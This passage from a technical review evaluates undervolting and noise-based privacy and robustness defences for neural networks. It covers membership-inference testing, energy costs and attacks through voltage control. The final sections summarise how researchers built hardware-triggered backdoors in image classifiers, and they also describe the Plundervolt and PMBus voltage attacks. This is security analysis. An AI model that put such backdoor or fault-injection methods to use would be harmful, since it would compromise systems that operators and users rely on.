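Testers can't train 20,000 models for every defence, so Aerni and colleagues plant canaries, records made to resemble the most exposed ones. They give 500 pictures random wrong labels, train 64 models with each picture in the training data of half of them, and run LiRA only on those pictures. The canaries have to suit the defence. SELENA withstands mislabelled pictures fairly well because its labels come from models that were not trained on the record. But if the training data also contain a near-copy of the mislabelled picture, the wrong label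 can leak through the copy. When the canaries were such pairs, the attack on SELENA identified 52.7% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

They re-tested five defences, and each leaked from two to more than fifty times as much on canaries as on random pictures. HAMP, one of the five, randomises the confidence scores when the model answers but keeps the order of the classes, much as MemGuard keeps the label. LiRA found 2.1% of members in the ordinary test, and a label-only attack that counts how many of 18 shifted and mirrored copies of a picture the model classifies correctly found almost three times as many.

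Noise at inference seems poorly suited to protecting a mislabelled record. Suppose a picture of a person carries the label "truck". A model that memorised it gives "truck" a probability of 0.999, and a model that never saw it gives 0.001, a difference of nearly 14 in $\phi$. If the noise has a spread of 2, that difference is seven times the spread. Noise large enough to hide it would also be much larger than the margins of ordinary pictures. VPP could still protect this record if the memorised label sat in a small pocket that the noise usually disrupts, which would also explain the one-sided loss in the gap test.

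Testing this would take little effort, because VPP's noise already exists in software. Carlini and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 model takes six minutes to train, so 64 would take about six and a half hours. The tester would add VPP's noise to all 64 models, average perhaps 100 outputs per canary and use each model in turn as the target. That gives 32,000 guesses, half on non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 16 false alarms.

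Aerni and colleagues also object to weak baselines, since papers usually compare a new defence with DP-SGD at a strict privacy setting, where DP-SGD's accuracy is poor. They tuned DP-SGD for accuracy, accepting a formal guarantee too loose to be meaningful ($\varepsilon$ in the thousands or far higher). At 91% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, it leaked at most a fifth as much on canaries as the other defences of similar accuracy. VPP's claim to beat DP-SGD by 33 percentage points on CIFAR-10 comes from a comparison with a version at $\varepsilon = 4$ that reached 52.2% accuracy. The two papers use different networks and amounts of training data, but even Aerni and colleagues' less accurate version of DP-SGD, at 88%, matches the accuracy of VPP's undefended AlexNet.

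### Standards from 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* faults earlier tests for attacking badly overfitted models. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, LiRA found 10.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. More varied training pictures and stronger regularisation (standard ways to limit overfitting) cut this to 2.7% and raised test accuracy from 93.6% to 94.1%. Fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet cut it to 0.5%, with 97.0% accuracy. Anyone who proposes noise at inference should therefore compare it with ordinary regularisation, which didn't reduce accuracy in these tests and can't be averaged away over repeated queries.

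The same paper sets three further requirements:

- The attacker must choose the threshold on reference models, without seeing which records the target trained on. Against the regularised network, an attacker who aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% got 0.033% on average.
- The evaluation must allow for the rarity of members. If 10% of the candidates are members, 91% of the records that this attack flags really are members. If 1% are, the figure is 67%.
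- The tester must repeat the training and the attack. At extremely low false-positive rates, LiRA flags very different records from one repetition to the next, though its ranking of records by risk is more stable.

VPP's tests used equal numbers of members and non-members. This makes attacks look more successful, so in this respect the tests were harder on the defence than real use would be. VPP doesn't report any repeated training runs.

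LiRA looks less dangerous under these requirements and more dangerous when tested with canaries. The requirements measure how far an attacker can trust a list of suspected members, while canaries test whether the model exposes anyone at all. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that even models that generalise well can expose records that are outliers, noisy or hard to classify. A hospital that owes confidentiality to every patient therefore needs the second kind of test, even if its model leaks little on average.

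### What a guarantee for noisy answers would need

Differential privacy can also cover noisy answers from a finished model, but only under conditions that VPP doesn't meet. Let $\Delta$ be the largest change in the model's answer that adding or removing one training record can cause, and let the answer carry bell-curve noise of spread $\sigma$. With $\Phi$ as the normal distribution function, no attacker who sees $n$ noisy answers to the same query can find members at a rate higher than

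$$TPR \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(FPR) + \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

The term on the right is the averaging attack again. The table gives the limit for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and noise twice as large as $\Delta$.

| Answers | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 100 | 97% |

The formula works only if $\Delta$ has a known limit, called the sensitivity. Ordinary training doesn't provide one, since a single record can change all the network's weights. DP-SGD creates a limit by capping the size of each record's gradient. Without that cap, the only safe assumption is that one record can change the model's output from complete certainty in one class to complete certainty in another, a distance of $\sqrt{2}$ between the two lists of probabilities. Noise twice as large has a standard deviation of 2.8, on probabilities that run from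 0 to 1. A perfectly confident ten-class model would then give the right class about one time in six.

The noise also has to come after everything that depends on the training data. VPP adds no noise in its later layers, although they were trained on the same records. Limiting the sensitivity of the early layers would therefore not protect the later ones.

The operator would also have to know the noise and be sure that it never falls below the assumed level. Undervolting doesn't guarantee this, and a run without errors returns the exact answer.

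Finally, the operator needs a query budget. Privacy accounting means adding up how much all the answers together could reveal and refusing further queries once the total reaches a set limit. Repeating a stored answer uses none of the budget, but every new input does, even a different record, because the answer may still depend on the person the attacker is targeting. The total also has to include all users who might pool their answers, so a popular service would soon have to stop answering.

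## What the defence costs to run

The undervolting papers present lower power use as an added benefit of the protection. The size of that benefit depends on how much of the saving requires hardware errors and how much the extra runs and upkeep add back. The table lists the published figures for each defence, compared with one ordinary run unless the row gives another baseline.

| Defence | Cost on clean inputs | Energy or power | Where the figure comes from |
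|---|---|---|---|
| Undervolting, one run (Majumdar and colleagues) | 7–20% of clean pictures get a different answer | 28–33% saved | Measured on an FPGA |
| Undervolting, two runs (Majumdar and colleagues) | 7–20% of clean pictures flagged | 67–72% added | The measured run plus one ordinary run |
| SecureVolt (Islam and colleagues) | 1.4–2.9 points of accuracy | 10–41% saved | Simulated 45-nanometre circuit |
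| VPP (Islam and colleagues) | 1.6–2.4 points | 29–61% saved | Measured on an FPGA, but not at the chosen noise settings |
| Undervolted training (Omidi and colleagues) | None reported | 34–39% saved, in training only | Apparently computed from the voltage |
| Approximate multiplier (Guesmi and colleagues) | 0.3–1 point | 51% saved, in the multiplier only | Simulated |
| Random precision (Fu and colleagues) | None, compared with ordinary adversarial training | 1.25–7.58 times the efficiency of earlier variable-precision chips | Simulated |
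| Random weight dropping (DNNShield) | 6% of clean pictures flagged | Roughly 60–110% added | Computed from running time and extra switching power on an FPGA |
| Stored noise (Ganesan and colleagues) | Less than 1 point | Less than 0.1% added | Simulated |

### Which savings were measured

Because switching power depends on the square of the voltage, lowering the supply from $V_0$ to $V$ at a fixed clock speed saves

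$$1 - \left(\frac{V}{V_0}\right)^2$$

of it, and anyone can work this out without a power meter. The next table compares this formula with the published savings.

| Source | Voltage | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omidi and colleagues, graphics card | 1.031 → 0.806 V | 38.9% | 38.8% |
| Omidi and colleagues, graphics card | 1.031 → 0.837 V | 34.1% | 33.9% |
| Islam and colleagues, SecureVolt | 1.0 → 0.90 V | 19.0% | 18.9% |
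| Islam and colleagues, SecureVolt | 1.0 → 0.76 V | 42.2% | 41.4% |
| Majumdar and colleagues, FPGA | 0.85 → 0.660 V | 39.7% | 28.4% |
| Islam and colleagues, VPP, FPGA | 0.852 → 0.637 V | 44.1% | 61.3% |
| Salami and colleagues, FPGA | 0.85 → 0.57 V | 55.0% | about 62% |

Omidi and colleagues almost certainly computed the graphics card savings rather than measuring them, because the figures match the formula to within 0.2 points and they describe no power measurement. The formula leaves out leakage, which falls more slowly than switching power, and the card's 24 GB of memory, which presumably draws as much power as before. If the core's switching made up two-thirds of the card's power and the rest stayed constant, the whole card would save about 26%, not 39%.

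SecureVolt's savings also fit the formula if the simulated circuit's nominal voltage is 1.0 V. Islam and colleagues did not measure the power of the processor on which they observed the errors. Their 41% saving is for the lowest voltage they simulated, where the fault rate is highest. They don't single out the saving at a fault rate of $10^{-5}$, which suited most of their networks.

Majumdar and colleagues measured the FPGA's power and running time while it classified pictures with VGG-16. The saving at 0.660 V was 28%, well short of the 40% the formula predicts. Part of the power they measured probably doesn't depend on the supply line whose voltage they lowered. The readings also look rough, because lowering the voltage from 0.656 to 0.652 V raised the saving from 28.6% to 33%, when the formula predicts an increase of less than one percentage point. The accelerator's control program crashed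 frequently at these voltages, and the group doesn't explain how it obtained complete runs.

VPP's claimed power saving of 29% to 61.3% is harder to accept. Islam and colleagues report that the board drew up to 7.75 W in the safe region and between 3 and 5.5 W in the critical region. Relative to 7.75 W, drawing 5.5 W saves 29% and drawing 3 W saves 61.3%, which matches the claimed range. But power in the safe region went as low as 3.5 W, so the two power ranges overlap widely, perhaps because they pool several networks. If so, the 61.3% may compare the least demanding network at the lowest voltage with the most demanding one at the highest. The paper gives no power figure for the noise settings it recommends, so the saving that goes with its privacy results is unknown.

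### How much of the saving needs errors

Manufacturers set the nominal voltage well above what a typical chip needs, and an operator can remove much of that safety margin without causing errors. On the ZCU104 board, VPP puts the start of the critical region at about 0.70 V. By the formula, lowering the voltage from 0.85 V to 0.70 V saves 32% of switching power with no errors. Lowering it to 0.66 V, where the chip makes errors, saves 40%. So 7.5 of the 40 points come from running the chip at voltages where it makes errors.

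An undefended chip at 0.70 V is a fair baseline for the defence. A single faulty run at 0.66 V uses 11% less switching power than that baseline.

Most of the saving measured on other chips also came from the error-free region. Salami and colleagues measured an average of 12.6 W for their FPGAs at nominal voltage. Removing the voltage margin gave 2.6 times as many operations per watt, or about 62% less power at the same speed. Continuing into the critical region improved efficiency by another 43%, but this saved only about 12 more percentage points of the original power and reduced accuracy. With a slower clock at 0.54 V, their lowest working voltage, accuracy held and efficiency was still 25% better than at the error-free limit, but the chip did 30% less work per second.

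*Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020) reports a more extreme split in power savings for the memory blocks that held a digit classifier's weights on an older FPGA. Removing the voltage safety margin saved more than 90% of the power. Lowering the voltage further saved another 60%, presumably of what remained, but reduced accuracy by more than 3%.

The same estimate can be made for SecureVolt's processor, whose voltages imply a base of roughly 0.98 V. Lowering that by 103 mV, the smallest drop at which Islam and colleagues saw errors, saves about 20% of the core's switching power. A drop of 115 mV, where the fault rate reaches one in 100,000, saves about 22%, so the extra undervolting that produces the errors meant to protect the network adds about two percentage points.

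On the graphics card, the errors hardly affect the power saving, because a trained network was about as accurate at the reduced voltage as at the nominal one. Anyone who runs or trains networks on that card could lower the voltage to save power, even with no interest in security.

### Second runs and repeated runs

Each extra run uses more energy than undervolting saves. Majumdar and colleagues measured a faulty run at 0.660 V at 0.716 of the normal energy, but their detector also needs a reference run without faults, which brings the total to 1.716. They do the reference run at nominal voltage, although a reduced voltage that causes no errors would work equally well. By the formula, a reference run at 0.70 V and a faulty run at 0.66 V together use 1.28 times the switching power of one run at nominal voltage. That is still 89% more than an undefended chip at 0.70 V would use.

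Operators who want a steadier answer would also have to repeat the faulty run and take a vote. If each faulty run uses 0.716 of the energy of an ordinary run, two already use 43% more energy than one ordinary run, and 25 use almost 18 times as much. Even if VPP's best figure, a 61% saving, were right, three faulty runs would use more energy than one ordinary run. A defence that depends on averaging or voting therefore increases energy use. Randomised smoothing needs a hundred or more runs for a useful guarantee, which is far beyond a phone's energy budget.

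### Recalibration in service

The operator has to keep adjusting the voltage as temperature and ageing change the fault rate, which can be checked by running multiplications with known answers. At a target of one error in 100,000, ten million of these produce about 100 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. ResNet-50 needs about four billion multiplications per picture, so one such check per picture adds only 0.25% to the work. The estimate may still be wrong for a real network, because the chance of an error depends on the numbers being multiplied, and the test numbers differ from the network's.

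Setting the voltage precisely enough is the harder part. If other chips are as sensitive as SecureVolt's processor, the 4 mV steps of the ZCU104 controller are too coarse, and so are the 6 mV steps of the tool Omidi and colleagues used on the graphics card. Temperature alone can shift the right setting by several millivolts. Salami and colleagues found that at 50 °C their boards could run 5 mV below the usual error-free limit with almost no loss of accuracy. On SecureVolt's processor, 5 mV would change the fault rate about 300-fold.

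Ageing reduces the power saving. If an FPGA used up the 12% margin that Juffinger and colleagues estimate for processors, the voltage that gives the right error rate would rise from 0.66 V to about 0.76 V, and the saving in switching power would fall from 40% to 20%.

If a chip's pattern of errors changes over time, the defence from Majumdar and colleagues also requires the device to retrain the network, so the device has to store the sample of training pictures and have hardware that can train. A training step takes roughly three times the computation of an ordinary run. One pass over the 7,700 ImageNet pictures in their sample would therefore use as much energy as about 23,000 ordinary runs. At a saving of 28% per run, the device would have to classify about 81,000 pictures to save that much energy. A camera that classifies 30 pictures a second would do so in 45 minutes, but a phone app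 that someone opens twice a day may never classify that many.

### Voltage control as a point of attack

Undervolting as a defence needs software that can lower the chip's voltage, and attackers have used that ability. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) describes Plundervolt, an attack on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX creates protected areas called enclaves, whose contents should be safe even from the operating system. An attacker who controls the operating system briefly lowers the voltage while an enclave computes, and can reconstruct whole cryptographic keys from the wrong results. *V0LTpwn* (2019) reports a similar attack that changed results in ordinary programs, the operating system's kernel and enclaves. The attacker also kept the neighbouring logical core busy to raise the temperature.

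Intel (2019) rated the flaw as high severity and listed the affected chips, mainly sixth- to tenth-generation Core processors and several Xeon families. According to Intel's support page, the fix locks the voltage to its default settings, and the risk exists only on systems with SGX enabled. The update disables the interface in model-specific register 0x150 (Chen and Oswald, 2023, *PMFault*), the same register that SecureVolt's experiment used. That experiment ran on an i7-5557U, a fifth-generation chip that isn't on Intel's list, so other researchers can presumably still repeat the measurement on that model, but the method doesn't work on later processors with the update.

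Undervolting is still possible on some machines. PCWorld quoted the Plundervolt researchers as telling people who do not use SGX that they need do nothing. Twelfth-generation and newer chips have a separate feature called Undervolt Protection. According to Intel's table of settings, the running system can lower the voltage only if the owner has switched off both this feature and certain Windows security features that depend on a hypervisor. An operator on recent Intel hardware would therefore have to turn off general protections to use undervolting as a defence. For processors with locked clock speeds, Intel supplies no undervolting tools and refers customers to the system manufacturer.

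The restriction also conflicts with the proposal to run the undervolted malware detector in a protected area that controls the voltage, because Intel's fix locks the voltage on affected chips when SGX is enabled.

FPGA boards take their voltage commands over a different route, the Power Management Bus (PMBus), which many servers also have. Chen and Oswald studied a Supermicro server board on which this bus connects the processor's voltage regulator to a small management chip. The board did not properly check who was sending the chip new firmware, so software with full control of the main processor could take over the chip and override the voltage the processor requested. Chen and Oswald produced the same errors in enclaves as Plundervolt, despite Intel's fix. They also permanently destroyed a processor rated for at most 1.52 V by raising its voltage as high as 2.84 V. Supermicro's next generation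 of boards filters commands on the bus and, as far as Chen and Oswald know, is not vulnerable.

The FPGA experiments used an external controller on this bus, but a device that recalibrates itself in the field would have to let its own software send voltage commands. A filter could block voltages that crash or damage the chip, but it could not stop an attacker from turning the defence off by returning the voltage to nominal, which is a safe setting. All these attackers already have full control of the operating system, so they could usually alter the network directly. The added danger from unlocking voltage control is mainly to other things on the same chip, such as keys in an enclave.

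### Answers that change between runs

Suppose a car with an undervolted chip misreads a stop sign. An investigator who feeds the recorded picture to the same chip may get the right answer, and nobody can replay the original run because the errors didn't come from a random seed. Testing before deployment is harder too. If a network gives a dangerous answer to some picture in 1% of runs, a tester has to run that picture about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. The result also holds only for the tested chip at that temperature, because the errors differ between chips and change with temperature.

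An attacker who supplies the model can also exploit small differences between chips. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) built networks that classify a chosen picture correctly on one graphics processor and wrongly on another. They used five Nvidia devices at normal settings, without undervolting. The devices add the same numbers in different orders, so their results differ in the last digits. In one example, a calculation whose exact answer is 1 gave 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

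The attack alternates between two steps. Ordinary training moves the decision boundary until the chosen picture lies almost exactly on it, with a penalty for large changes to the weights. The attacker then reorders weights or flips five bits in them to produce 256 candidate networks per round, and looks for one on which the two devices give different answers. Across three image networks, the attack worked in at least roughly 94% of attempts on nearly every pair of devices. It failed only for one network on two versions of the A100 that computed identical results. The altered networks typically kept 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the change.

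If its errors are large enough to matter, an undervolted chip's outputs differ from the exact model's much more than two graphics processors' outputs differ from each other. If the errors recur in the same places, an attacker who knows the pattern could probably plant a backdoor that activates on that one chip, while the exact model that the developers tested behaves normally. If the errors change on every run, the attacker can't choose the outcome, but an image on the decision boundary would get the wrong label about half the time.

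Möller and colleagues tested whether adding random noise to the picture removes the backdoor. They measured the noise in units in the last place, the gap between one floating-point number and the next. The backdoors still worked with noise of up to about 1,000 units, roughly one part in 10,000, but failed quickly beyond that. The undervolted graphics card mostly flipped low-order bits, the smallest of which are worth one unit, so such errors probably wouldn't remove these backdoors. Changing the number of pictures per batch stopped some backdoors but didn't affect others. With the network running at mixed precision, 10% to 25% of the backdoors still worked.

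Retraining worked far better. After a single training step on clean data, 6% of the backdoors survived in one network and less than 0.5% in the other two. This favours the design from Majumdar and colleagues, whose on-device retraining would probably remove such a backdoor as a side effect. SecureVolt and VPP, by contrast, advertise that an operator can undervolt a finished network without retraining. If the network came from an untrusted supplier, the operator should still retrain it briefly before lowering the voltage.
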